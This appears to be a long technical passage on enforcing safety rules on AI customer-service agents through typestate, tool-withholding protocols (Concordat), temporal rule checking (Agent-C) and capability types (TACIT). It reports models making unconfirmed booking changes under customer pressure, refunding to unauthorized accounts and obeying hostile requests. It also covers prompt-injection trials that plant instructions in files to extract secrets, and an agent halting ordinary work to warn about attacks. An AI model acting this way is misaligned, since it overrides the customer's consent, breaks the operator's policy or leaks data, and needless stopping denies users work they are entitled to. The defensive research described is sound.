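With ten people in each group, a gap of seven to two could be luck. If the language made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 7 percent of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). The same gap appeared in two tasks, which is more convincing, although the same people did both.

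The comparison also has confounds. The two languages run on different blockchains, and Solidity programmers guard against a known attack on theirs by recording what they owe and letting recipients collect it later. This made the Solidity tasks more complicated. Coblenz and colleagues also did not let participants test their programs, because people vary widely in how well they test and debug. Compiler errors were therefore the main feedback participants got, which favors the language with the stricter compiler. With tests, the Solidity group might have found some of the missing payments.

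The study supports ownership more than typestate. The common bugs in the Solidity participants' code involved lost or duplicated assets, which ownership catches, and the study's design can't separate the effects of the two features. The study does show that some programmers can learn such a type system in an afternoon.

### States known only at run time

When the harness calls `verify`, the customer's code may be right or wrong, so the compiler can't know which state the session will be in afterward. An agent makes this harder, because the harness has to store the session between turns and respond to whichever tool the model calls next.

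The usual remedy in Rust is an `enum`, a type that lists the possible cases:

```rust
enum AnySession {
    Unverified(Session<Unverified>),
    Verified(Session<Verified>),
    Confirmed(Session<Confirmed>),
}

// The model has called the refund tool.
match stored {
    AnySession::Unverified(s) => ask_for_code(s),
    AnySession::Verified(s)   => ask_to_confirm(s),
    AnySession::Confirmed(s)  => pay_and_report(s),
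}
```

The `match` is a runtime check, so the harness can't determine whether it can pay the refund until the call arrives. The compiler still ensures that only the last branch receives a session with a `refund` method. If a developer adds a fourth state, the code also won't compile until the `match` handles it. A catch-all branch, which Rust permits, removes that second check.

Where two paths joined, Heuer's returns component used a general-purpose type called `Either`, with the cases `Left` and `Right`. Two reviewers disliked it. One pointed out that the names don't show which case is which, and that the type has no case for a third outcome. An `enum` with descriptive names avoids both problems.

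NIL had the same remedy, and its designers thought the inconvenience was useful. Suppose a program creates a message only if x is 2 and later sends it only if x is 2. The program is correct, but NIL rejects it because the message's state is ambiguous in between. Strom argued that a later programmer might change x in the middle, and that an explicit test for the message would be clearer. Ten years later, Strom and Yellin (1993), in *Extending Typestate Checking Using Conditional Liveness Analysis*, called the approach inconvenient and inflexible. Their algorithm worked backward from each use of a variable and could prove such programs safe without an extra runtime check. An agent harness would still need the check, because nothing in the program text determines which tool the model will call.

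A developer can also store the state in an ordinary field instead of using typestate. Brown University's *Implementing an Object-Oriented Design Pattern*, a chapter of an edition of the standard Rust book, does this for a blog post that moves from draft to review to publication. The program then has one type to store and no `enum` to unpack, but a call in the wrong order still compiles, so the object has to handle it at run time.

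### Five facts, thirty-two states

The refund session has only three states because its steps happen in a fixed order. Suppose the shop also requires a fraud check, a manager's approval and a valid gift card, in any order. With the identity check and the confirmation, that makes five independent yes-or-no facts and 2⁵ = 32 possible states, too many to write a separate `impl` block for each.

NIL avoided this by combining states field by field, so the state of a message is a list of the states of its fields. Rust programmers can do the same with one type parameter for each fact. With three facts, the method for the identity check looks like this:

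```rust
impl<C, F> Session<Unverified, C, F> {
    pub fn verify(self, code: &str)
        -> Result<Session<Verified, C, F>, Self> { /* ... */ }
}
```

Here `C` and `F` stand for the states of the confirmation and the fraud check. The method works for all their combinations and leaves both unchanged. This treats the two facts as independent, but they may not be. If the customer switches gift cards, the earlier confirmation should lapse. The programmer has to write that into the method that changes the card, and the code will still compile if they forget. An `enum` that stores the session between turns would again need a case for every combination.

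Alternatively, `refund` could require five separate pieces of evidence, each from its own smart constructor. This takes five types instead of 32 states, but it no longer ties the evidence to one session. The harness could combine one customer's identity check with another's approval, unless it tags the evidence with something like Noonan's invisible names.

Forcing the steps into a fixed order also removes most of the combinations, but the harness then rejects some harmless sequences, such as running the fraud check before the identity check. *Retrofitting Typestates into Rust* presents a small language, built from Rust macros, that generates the code from a developer's description of the states. It also runs some checks on the design of the state machine, but the developer still has to decide what the states are.

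### A row that two servers can load

A harness that runs on several servers usually keeps its sessions in a database. Suppose a customer has confirmed a refund of 2,000 cents and a network problem delivers the refund request to two servers. Each server loads the same row, creates a `Session<Confirmed>` from it, and calls `refund` once, which uses up its own copy. Together they refund 4,000 cents. The balance check allows both refunds because the order had 5,000 cents left. Both programs obey Rust's ownership rules, which guarantee one owner for each value in a program's memory but don't limit how many copies of a database row the servers can load.

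Obsidian has to allow for this because many people use the same contract. A bidder can't own the auction, so the `bid` operation works through a *shared* reference, whose type doesn't specify the auction's state. The code therefore has to check that the auction is open before accepting the money. This check is reliable because the blockchain runs the whole operation as a transaction.

A refund harness can treat the session's state as it treats the balance, with one statement that both tests and updates it:

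```sql
UPDATE sessions
SET state = 'verified'
WHERE id = 'S-88' AND state = 'confirmed';
```

Only the first server's update matches a confirmed session, so the second server must not pay. The harness should run this update in the same transaction as the balance update and create the `Session<Confirmed>` only after both succeed.

The database now enforces the rule that each confirmation authorizes only one refund, and the Rust compiler can't detect a missing condition in the SQL. The types still protect the code between loading the row and making the payment, as long as the function that turns a row into a session is private and creates a `Confirmed` state only after the update succeeds.

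## Enforcing call order on a model at run time

Typestate constrains the harness, but the model can still request a refund before anyone has checked the customer's identity. The harness could return an error. Concordat, a Python library from October 2026, instead hides each tool until the model is allowed to use it. Agent-C, a research system from December 2025, checks every call against rules about earlier calls and database contents.

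### Calls made too early

Models call tools in the wrong order. *CostBench* (Qian, Su et al., 2025) tested ten models on planning trips with a chain of tools, each of which needs an identifier that an earlier one returns. A model might search for destinations and then skip to the second filtering step, without the list that the first step produces. *CostBench* calls this an "inaccessible call". Although the prompt explained the correct order, the models made 1,093 inaccessible calls in the main test, compared with 49 calls that had a wrong tool name or badly formed parameters.

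Three models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o) made 979 of the inaccessible calls. GPT-5 made one and Gemini 2.5 Pro made none, so the best models of 2025 had almost stopped making this mistake on short tasks.

An early call in CostBench is also harmless, because it fails without the missing identifier. A refund tool has no such dependency unless a developer builds one in, so a call to `refund` before anyone has verified the customer succeeds and pays out the money. A model that knows the right order may also depart from it because a customer insists.

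### A protocol that withholds tools

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, applies typestate to the conversation between a model and its tools. The developer writes the agent as a Python class whose methods are the tools, and marks each method with the state in which the model may call it and the state that follows. From these marks Concordat builds a *finite-state machine*, a fixed set of states with labeled transitions between them. Formally, a protocol is

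P = (S, A, s₀, F, δ)

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, s₀ the initial state and F the set of final states. The function δ(s, a) gives the states that action a can lead to from state s. There may be several, because the next state can depend on what the tool returns. Sikaroudi's first example happens to be a refund agent:

| State | Permitted action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | `verify_identity` | verified, or denied if the check fails |
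| verified | `propose_refund` | awaiting approval |
| awaiting approval | `approve_refund`, which only a person can decide | refunded or denied |
| refunded or denied | none | none |

When Python loads the class, Concordat checks that the protocol is well formed, which means that it meets five conditions:

1. There is at least one final state.
2. Final states permit no actions.
3. Every permitted action leads to at least one state.
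4. A session can reach every state from the initial one.
5. A session can reach a final state from every state.

Suppose a developer adds a state called "fraud review" and forgets to add a tool that leaves it. The fifth condition fails, and Concordat rejects the class with an error that names the state. Without the check, some customers would reach a state where the model has no legal tool to call. The condition guarantees only that a way out exists, so a model can still go around a loop in the protocol until the session reaches its limit on tokens or tool calls.

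On each turn, Concordat sends the model only the definitions of tools that the current state permits. For example, the model receives no refund tool before the identity check. If it calls one anyway, it gets an error and the function never runs. Concordat also turns off parallel tool calls, because the model could otherwise send two calls at once, and the second would not account for the state that the first leads to.

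Withholding a tool is a coarse version of strict decoding. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a finer version that changes token probabilities while the model writes a tool's name and arguments, so it can act on a single unsafe value. This requires control over the decoder, whereas any harness can withhold tools from the list, though an MCP server may not.

A changing tool list can mislead a model. In Sikaroudi's first live run, a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list. Sikaroudi then added an explanation to the prompt, and each tool result now ends with the actions the model may take next.

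### Subclasses that skip a step

A company might write one agent that follows its refund policy and let other teams extend it by *subclassing*, or defining a new class that inherits the old one's tools and adds its own. Suppose one of these teams adds a tool `instant_refund` that leads straight from "start" to "refunded". Concordat rejects the new class and lists the steps the tool skips.

To find such shortcuts, Concordat takes every possible run of the new agent and erases the actions that the parent class does not have. The remaining actions must be a run that the parent permits. Whenever the new agent enters a state that the parent also has, the remaining actions must be able to bring the parent to that state too. Erasing `instant_refund` leaves an empty run, so the parent would still be in "start" while the new agent is in "refunded". Because both machines are finite, Concordat can check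 all the combinations of their states. It also requires that any decision the parent reserves for a person stay with a person.

The rule covers the protocol but not the code inside the tools. A new tool that begins and ends in "start" passes the check because erasing it changes nothing, but its Python code could still send money to a card. As with the TypeScript function `payRefund`, the company has to prevent other code from using the payment library.

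### Customers who push back

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of tau-bench. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The standard agent had this rule in its prompt and had access to all the tools at every turn. The Concordat agent used a protocol with two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". It could look things up in either state but could change the database only in "confirmed". A message from the customer containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moved the session to "confirmed", and any other message moved it back.

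With cooperative customers, neither agent broke the rule. Sikaroudi then told the simulated customers to be in a hurry and to answer the agent's first request for confirmation with something like "just do it and stop asking" instead of yes. If the agent asked again, they said yes, so an agent could still complete every task without breaking the rule.

| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
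|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 112 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | standard | 20 of 50 | 13 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

In one gpt-4.1 conversation, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights and answered the request for confirmation with the stock complaint. The standard agent created a new booking nobody had asked for, later changed the original too, and failed the task. The Concordat agent explained that it needed a clear yes, got one, and made the single correct change.

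But in the first of three Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still earned full reward, because tau-bench compares the final database with the expected one, and the customer had wanted the change. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. In tau-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, it reports that between 27 and 78 percent of the recorded successes concealed a violation. That range relies on GPT-5 as the judge and includes faults other than order errors, such as misstating the policy to the customer.

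Concordat's effect on task success is less certain. With Haiku, 13 runs succeeded only with the standard agent and 6 only with Concordat, a difference that could be due to chance. In 11 of those 13, the Concordat agent gave up and transferred the customer to a human, while the standard agent made the change without the customer saying yes. Sikaroudi then added three sentences to the prompt telling the agent to keep asking. In the later gpt-4.1 test, the Concordat agent transferred 7 customers and the standard agent 11. But the model had also changed, so the new sentences may not explain the improvement.

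### What a "yes" covers

Concordat's zero violation counts follow from the design of the experiment. The gate opens only if the customer's latest message contains a yes, and the metric counts a change as unconfirmed only if that message doesn't, so no model behind this gate could have produced a violation. The informative results are the standard agent's violations and the task success rates. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of the flagged changes. In 47 cases the customer had clearly not agreed, and in the other two the customer had said "go ahead".

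Checking for a keyword is a poor way to test condition 6, that the customer agreed to this refund. The check rejects "go ahead" and, as Sikaroudi points out, accepts "yes, but not that one". A "yes" also lets the agent use every tool that changes the database, with any arguments, until the customer's next message. If a customer answers "yes" to a question about their address, the agent could then issue a refund that nobody had mentioned.

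Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button, for real use. The button's text and its effect both matter. *Authorization Closure Graph*, a framework by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, ties each approval to one displayed action and to the current version of the facts behind it. For the refund, a confirmation c would then permit a call a only if

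action(c) = a ∧ version(c) = version(order(a)) ∧ ¬used(c)

The first part requires the same tool, order, amount and destination that the customer saw. The second fails if the order has changed since then, for example because an employee issued a refund by phone. The third prevents one click from causing two payments.

The harness should also generate the text beside the button from the call's actual arguments. Otherwise a model could write "I'll refund your headphones" above a call that refunds a different order. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes it a design principle to show the person the tool and recipient that the monitor recorded, rather than the agent's paraphrase.

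The display should also include consequences. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a traveler uses a nonrefundable $500 certificate for a $348 fare and loses the remaining $152. The traveler may have agreed to the flight without noticing the loss, so the framework asks the traveler to approve the loss separately.

Wang and colleagues cancel only the approvals that depend on what changed, because asking again after every change would tire customers, who may then stop reading the confirmations. If a customer has approved refunds on two orders and then changes the amount on one, the agent only has to ask again about that one.

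Even an exact confirmation can rest on a misunderstanding. A customer who says "refund the headphones" may have bought two pairs and may confirm the refund without checking the order number. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes that the agent may act on such a request if each open point is settled by its observations, decided by the user, or disclosed to the user while the action can still be undone. A search that finds only one order with headphones would settle which order the customer means. If it finds two, the agent has to ask, because a refund is hard to reverse and the shop can't rely on telling the customer afterward.

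### Rules about the whole history

Concordat remembers only the current state. Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, developed, keeps a trace of every tool call with its arguments, its result and relevant facts from the database. A developer writes rules about the trace with predicates such as `before`, `after` and `forall`. Adapted to the refund tool, one of their rules looks like this:

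```
before(
  refund(order_id=o), True,
  f: find_user_id_by_email(email=.*),
  output(f) == state(order_belongs_to(o))
)
```

Before any refund on an order `o`, the agent must have looked up a customer by email, and the lookup must have returned the owner of `o`. (The benchmark accepts knowledge of the email address as identification, which a real shop should not.) Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists":

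∀t. tool(t) = refund ⇒ ∃t′ < t. tool(t′) = find_user_id_by_email ∧ output(t′) = owner(order(t))

Suppose the earlier lookup returned customer C-311 and the model proposes a refund on ORD-204817. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and uses an SMT solver to check whether the trace and the rules can be true together. If C-311 owns the order, they can. If another customer owns it, the solver finds no solution, because no later call can change what happened before the refund, and Agent-C rejects the call.

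A rule can also concern later calls, for example by requiring an agent that opens a file to close it later. When the agent opens the file, the solver can still find a possible later call that closes it, so Agent-C permits the call. Agent-C reports an error if the agent tries to finish with the file open. The solver is most useful for rules like this. For a `before` rule, all the earlier calls have known values, so an ordinary loop through the trace, like the function `verified` in F*, could check the rule.

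With open-weight models, Agent-C works inside the decoder. It checks the type of each argument as the model generates it, then runs the solver when the call is complete but before the tool runs. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C goes back to the start of the tool's name and has the model generate the call again from there. Commercial providers don't expose all the token probabilities, so for their models Agent-C has to discard the call and resend the whole prompt. Both methods enforce the rules equally well, but resending the prompt is wasteful. With the small model Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, resending produced 67 percent more output tokens than working inside the decoder, and it completed 37 percent of the tasks instead of 42 percent.

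### Refunds to the wrong account

Condition 5 requires the money to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The retail policy in tau-bench contains the same rule, and Kamath and colleagues express it as a condition on the tool that processes returns:

```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
  || contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

The first half checks in the database whether the customer paid for the order with this method. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, even though its prompt contained the policy. With Agent-C, the model refused and passed the case to a human.

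The second half is weaker than the policy because it tests only whether the identifier contains "gift_card". It would accept a card that does not exist or belongs to someone else, unless the tool itself checks. Agent-C's database queries include `payment_method_works`, which tests whether the order's owner has a given payment method. A developer could use a query of that kind here.

Kamath and colleagues ran two commercial models on the ordinary tau-bench tasks, with and without Agent-C. They measured *conformance*, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the encoded policies, and *utility*, the share in which it both followed them and completed the task.

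| Model and domain | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with it | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The 100 percent again follows from the design. Kamath and colleagues prove that any call Agent-C lets through keeps the trace within the rules, so the figure confirms that the software works but does not test whether the rules are right. Enforcement did not make the agents less useful, but the gains in utility are small. Without enforcement, Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 30 percent of runs on the airline tasks, and preventing those violations raised its utility by only 1.5 percentage points. Most of the runs in which Agent-C prevented a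 violation evidently failed for some other reason.

The difference was larger with hostile customers. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer wanted something the policy forbids, such as canceling another person's order. Without Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29 percent of these tasks and GPT-5 in 4 percent, while with Agent-C neither model did so in any of them. This measure depends less on the rules, because the team listed the harmful calls for each task by hand.

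Agent-C's treatment of consent is less convincing. It adds a tool called `action_confirmed` and a rule that the agent must call it, with the name of the action and the order number, before any change to the database. This ties the confirmation to one order, unlike Concordat's keyword. But the model makes the call, and nothing checks it against what the customer wrote. If the model mistook "just do it and stop asking" for agreement, it would record a confirmation and the solver would accept it. The proofs in F* would accept a model's call to `mark_verified` in the same way. The rule also requires only some earlier confirmation, so a single one could cover two refunds on the same order.

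### Rules written by a model

Writing such rules takes skill, so Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write them from the English policy. They also gave it the tool descriptions, one example rule and a list of available database queries. With these rules, Qwen3-8B reached 100 percent conformance and 42.1 percent utility on the ordinary retail tasks, the same as with the handwritten rules.

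The paper prints only one pair of rules side by side, and that pair gives less reason for confidence. Both rules govern `get_user_details`, which returns a customer's personal data. The handwritten rule requires the agent to identify a customer first and then request only that customer's details. The model's clause for this tool requires a successful email lookup but doesn't check that the requested details belong to the customer who was identified. Under that clause, an agent that had identified customer C-311 could read anyone's details.

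The model's rule also contains six checks on other tools, such as the one that cancels an order. Kamath and colleagues regard these checks as superfluous but correct. But the model joined them with "or", and a `before` rule is automatically true in a conversation that never calls its tool. If the agent leaves at least one of the six tools unused, the whole group is true and excludes nothing.

Kamath and colleagues consider both versions correct, and they found no reason to doubt this in the benchmark results. However, they tested the model's rules only on ordinary tasks, in which customers ask about their own accounts. The hostile tasks, in which some customers try to access other people's orders, would have been a better test.

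### One order and one customer

Concordat's refund protocol is in the state "verified" after any successful identity check, regardless of which customer passed it or which order the model names next. To link the customer to the order, a finite-state machine would need a separate state for every combination of the two, and a shop gains new combinations every day. The first-order rule needs only the variable `o`, which stands for any order, past or future. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses variables similarly, for example to require that every entity in an agent's answer appear in some tool's result.

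A Concordat developer can still enforce condition 3 by calling a function like `findOwnedOrder` inside `propose_refund`. The refund is then equally safe, but the check is ordinary Python code that doesn't appear in Concordat's diagram. A subclass could override `propose_refund` and omit the check without breaking the protocol. In Agent-C, the rule itself includes the connection between order and customer, so a reviewer can read it there.

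With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C, compared with 333 seconds without any guardrail. The rules also depend on database queries such as `order_belongs_to`, which somebody has to write correctly. Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the data while the agent is running. An employee who refunds an order by phone during that time violates this assumption, so the final balance check still belongs in the database.

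A shop can combine the two approaches. The harness can hide `refund` until the identity check has succeeded, so the model doesn't propose calls that would fail, and then check each proposed refund against rules that refer to the specific order and customer.

Both approaches need facts in a form that software can compare. When a tool returns prose, *MENTOR* uses a second language model to turn it into labels, such as whether a distance is at least 500 kilometers, and then applies fixed rules to the labels. A shop could likewise have a model label the customer's messages as "agreed" or "did not agree". The model would handle "go ahead" and "yes, but not that one" better than a keyword does, but if it misread a message, the money could be released without the customer's agreement.

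## Agents that write typed programs instead of single calls

Concordat and Agent-C check each tool call as it arrives, because the tool and its arguments are not known until then. If the model instead writes a short program that calls several tools, a type checker can check the program before any of it runs, and only accepted programs run. Static checking then applies to the model's own output, whereas in most of the earlier systems it covered only the harness.

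### One program for several calls

With single calls, refunding everything left on an order takes at least two turns. The model calls a lookup tool, reads the figures 8,000 and 3,000 in the result, works out the difference and writes 5,000 into a call to `refund`. Now suppose the harness offers three functions in Scala, a statically typed language:

```scala
def findOrder(id: String): Option[OwnedOrder]
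def refund(order: OwnedOrder, cents: Int): Receipt
def tellCustomer(text: String): Unit
```

The model can do the whole job in one program:

```scala
findOrder("ORD-204817") match
  case Some(order) =>
    val receipt = refund(order, order.total - order.refunded)
    tellCustomer(s"We have refunded ${receipt.cents} cents.")
  case None =>
    tellCustomer("I can't find that order on your account.")
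```

The compiler checks how a program passes results from one tool to the next. It rejects a program that passes the string "ORD-204817" directly to `refund`, reads a misspelled field of the receipt, or uses the result of `findOrder` without handling the case where no order exists.

With single calls, the harness has to look up the order again each time the model writes its number. A typed program passes the `OwnedOrder` from `findOrder` to `refund` in a variable, so the model never has to copy it out as text. The lookup is still a runtime check, but the compiler ensures that the program includes it.

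The amount is less secure, because a program that calls `refund(order, order.total)` also compiles, and asks for 8,000 cents. A refinement type on `refund` would catch this. It would even reject the program above, because a fully refunded order has nothing left to refund and the amount must be positive. The model would then have to add an `if`, as a Liquid Haskell programmer does. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such refinements as a natural next step for its system, which does not have them yet. The database would still need to check the balance at payment time.

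When the compiler rejects a program, the harness sends the error messages back and the model tries again. The system in *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) limits the number of attempts and then falls back to single calls. The fallback makes the agent more reliable, but if the harness depends on the compiler for safety, the single calls must go through equivalent runtime checks.

If a program contains a type error, the compiler rejects it before any of it runs. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns a sentence where the caller asked for a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance is still 100. An ordinary Python interpreter would have subtracted the 50 before detecting the problem. Compiling doesn't protect against failures at run time. If a program issues a refund and then can't send an email because the mail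 server is down, the refund stands.

### Capabilities in TACIT

A type such as `OwnedOrder` describes data but doesn't restrict what else a program does, such as opening a file or contacting a server. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds this restriction with TACIT, an MCP server from the Swiss university EPFL. The agent sends Scala code to TACIT as the argument of an ordinary tool call, so existing agents can use it without modification.

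TACIT relies on *capabilities*. In Metere's scheme a capability was a name in a manifest, but here it is a value in the program, such as a file handle, and code can write to the file only if it holds that value. Scala 3 has an experimental feature called *capture checking* that records in a function's type which capabilities the function uses:

- `String -> Unit` takes a string, returns nothing of interest and uses no capabilities. Programmers call such a function *pure*.
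- `String ->{f} Unit` may use the capability `f`.
- `String => Unit` may use any capability.

The compiler infers the set from the function's body. Where the type allows the set D, the compiler accepts a function that uses the set C only if C ⊆ D. It therefore accepts a pure function anywhere, but where the type requires a pure function, it rejects one that uses a file.

TACIT uses this rule to protect confidential data. When the agent's program reads a file from a protected folder, it receives a wrapper instead of a plain string:

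```scala
trait Classified[+T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The program can work on the contents only by passing a function to `map`. The arrow in `T -> U` means the function must be pure, and `map` wraps the result again. A program can count the words in a secret document this way, but it can't send them anywhere.

For tasks that require reading, such as summarizing a contract, TACIT offers a separate language model that the user trusts, such as one on the user's own machine. This model reads the contents and returns a wrapped answer. If the program prints a wrapped value, the user sees the text on a separate channel, while the model that wrote the program receives only `Classified(****)`.

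### A closure that writes to a file

Odersky and colleagues collected programs that the compiler rejected in their tests. In one, the agent had a wrapped list of security recommendations and tried to save it:

```scala
requestFileSystem(".") {
  val outFile = access("secrets/docs/security-recs.txt")
  classifiedRecs.map { content =>
    outFile.write(content)
  }
}
```

The part in the inner braces is a *closure*, a function that can use variables from the code around it. The compiler reasons as follows:

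1. `outFile` is a capability, because holding it allows a program to write to the file.
2. The closure uses `outFile`, so its type is `String ->{outFile} Unit`.
3. `map` requires a pure function, which here means the type `String -> Unit`, with the empty set.
4. {outFile} ⊄ {}, so the closure does not fit.

The error message names both types and adds that `outFile` "cannot flow into capture set {}". The code never runs.

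The path suggests that the agent was saving the text inside the protected folder, which TACIT permits through the `writeClassified` function. The compiler still rejects the closure because its type records that it writes to a file, but not where the file is. The rejection does little harm, since the agent can read the error message and use `writeClassified` instead.

A sandbox limits the files and servers that a program can reach, but it would not prevent this kind of leak. An agent may be allowed both to read a private file and to send text to the company that hosts its model. The leak happens when the text it sends includes data from the file.

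### Permissions that end with the block

In the example, `requestFileSystem` creates the file capability and passes it to the code between the outer braces, the only place it is valid. The compiler rejects a program that tries to keep the capability by returning a function that opens a file later, because that function's type would mention the capability, and the type of the block's result isn't allowed to. An agent therefore can't carry a permission from one turn of a conversation into the next.

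A shop could use the same pattern for condition 4, which requires the agent to verify the customer's identity first. A function `withVerifiedCustomer(code)` would compare the code with the one on file and, if they match, run a block that holds the capability to make refunds. The model's program couldn't issue refunds outside the block or save the capability to use for another customer.

Some limits still need runtime checks. `requestFileSystem` takes a folder and rejects any path outside it. The path is a string that the program may compute as it runs, so the library checks it when the program opens the file.

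Full Scala has features that would let a program get around all this, so TACIT compiles the agent's code in *safe mode*, a restricted subset of the language. Safe mode forbids unchecked casts, reflection (looking up parts of a program by name while it runs) and annotations that switch checks off. It also allows only library functions that someone has declared safe. A model writing in safe mode therefore can't forge an `OwnedOrder` with a cast, as any file can in TypeScript, which makes smart constructors considerably more trustworthy. The library is the weak point, because a programmer can mark a module with `@assumeSafe` and the compiler then treats it as safe without checking.

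In *L3M* (2026), an agent can give itself a new tool by writing a program in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The program must declare its effects, so one that fetches a web page without declaring network access does not type-check. The new tool can use only capabilities the agent already had. Checking the program can itself be dangerous because Lean can run parts of it in the process, so L3M first inspects the syntax for anything that should not run.

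### Secrets with and without the wrapper

To test TACIT, Odersky and colleagues set up a small software project with a folder of secrets, such as passwords for online services. They wrote 12 ordinary tasks and paired each with 10 attacks that planted instructions in the files the agent would read, for a total of 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user openly asked for the secrets or pretended to have the authority to see them. They ran each of two models through all 131 trials twice, once with the `Classified` wrapper and once with secrets as plain strings. The table gives the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

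| Model and trials | With the wrapper | Plain strings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, planted instructions (120) | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious users (11) | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5, planted instructions (120) | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious users (11) | 100% | 27.3% |

Over all 131 trials, Sonnet kept the secrets in 98.5 percent without the wrapper and MiniMax in 91.6 percent.

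The 100 percent figures mostly confirm that the software works as designed, since a model that never receives a secret can't repeat it. The results for ordinary tasks are more informative, because they show whether the agents could still do their work. Sonnet completed 99.2 percent of the 120 task trials with the wrapper and 83.3 percent without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0 percent with it and 88.3 percent without. Sonnet's large gain is probably weak evidence about types, because without the wrapper it often ran out of time or turns, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack when it should have finished the task.

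The guarantee also depends on someone marking the right folders as protected. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that, even then, a program could reveal a little about a secret through how long it takes to run, and that the compiler can't check any outside command the program starts.

The team also ran AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks with planted instructions, in banking, office work, messaging and travel. One attack succeeded under the benchmark's scoring. The agent booked the hotel the user had asked for but quoted a review in which the attacker recommended another. Odersky and colleagues call the overall share of completed tasks comparable to that of CaMeL, an earlier defense that tracks data while running a restricted form of Python, but individual results differed widely. With OpenAI's o4-mini, TACIT completed 53 percent of the office tasks and CaMeL 81 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro,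 TACIT completed 64 percent of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1 percent.

LACUNA, from the same group and with the same capability checking, let through 8 of 1,898 attacks on the same tasks. Zhao and colleagues note that capabilities don't stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a permission it needs for its task. A refund agent needs permission to make refunds, so capabilities wouldn't stop a customer from talking it into a wrong one.

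### Customer service in Scala

Writing typed programs could also make an agent perform worse, since models are trained on far less Scala than Python. Odersky and colleagues tested this on tau2-bench with two versions of each agent. One called the benchmark's tools in the usual way, and the other had a single tool, `run`, which accepted Scala code. They ran every task ten times and averaged the results.

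| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, Scala | Retail, tool calls | Retail, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Scala was ahead in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. But on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 solved five fewer bugs through TACIT than with ordinary tools (41.7 percent versus 43.3 percent).

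Compiling added little overhead. Between 0.32 and 7.93 percent of the programs on tau2-bench needed a retry, depending on the model and the domain, and those took 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. Compiling usually took less than a second. One common error came from dollar amounts in messages. In Scala's text templates a dollar sign introduces a variable, so a message containing "$50" doesn't compile unless the model doubles the sign.

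LACUNA's results on tau2-bench are much less favorable. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it solved 76.0 percent of 392 tasks, compared with 90.0 percent for the benchmark's ordinary tool-calling agent. The abstract calls this "on par", which is hard to reconcile with a 14-point gap. In retail the gap was 22 points, and the compiler rejected 22.4 percent of the programs. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rejection rate ranged from 3.2 percent in retail to 89 percent in telecom.

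TACIT's agent writes code inside an ordinary conversation loop, while LACUNA's code can also call the model again and so direct the rest of the work. Their tests also used different models, and Zhao and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. TACIT's results show that models can write typed programs without losing accuracy, while LACUNA's show that this depends on how the system is set up.

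### Order numbers that are still strings

It would be easy to read the gains on tau2-bench as evidence that richer types make agents more accurate. The functions that TACIT offered don't support that reading. This is the one for returning items in the retail domain:

```scala
def returnDeliveredOrderItems(
  orderId: String,
  itemIds: List[String],
  paymentMethodId: String): Order
```

A program compiles even if it swaps the order number and the payment method, or returns somebody else's order to a stranger's card. Similarly, the airline function `cancelReservation` accepts any string as the reservation number. In the banking tasks from AgentDojo, `sendMoney` takes the recipient as a string and the amount as a `Double`, which allows negative numbers and fractions of a cent.

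Odersky and colleagues say that these interfaces mirror the JSON schemas "one-to-one". The compiler therefore checks almost nothing that the schema leaves out, and the gains are not evidence about semantic preconditions.

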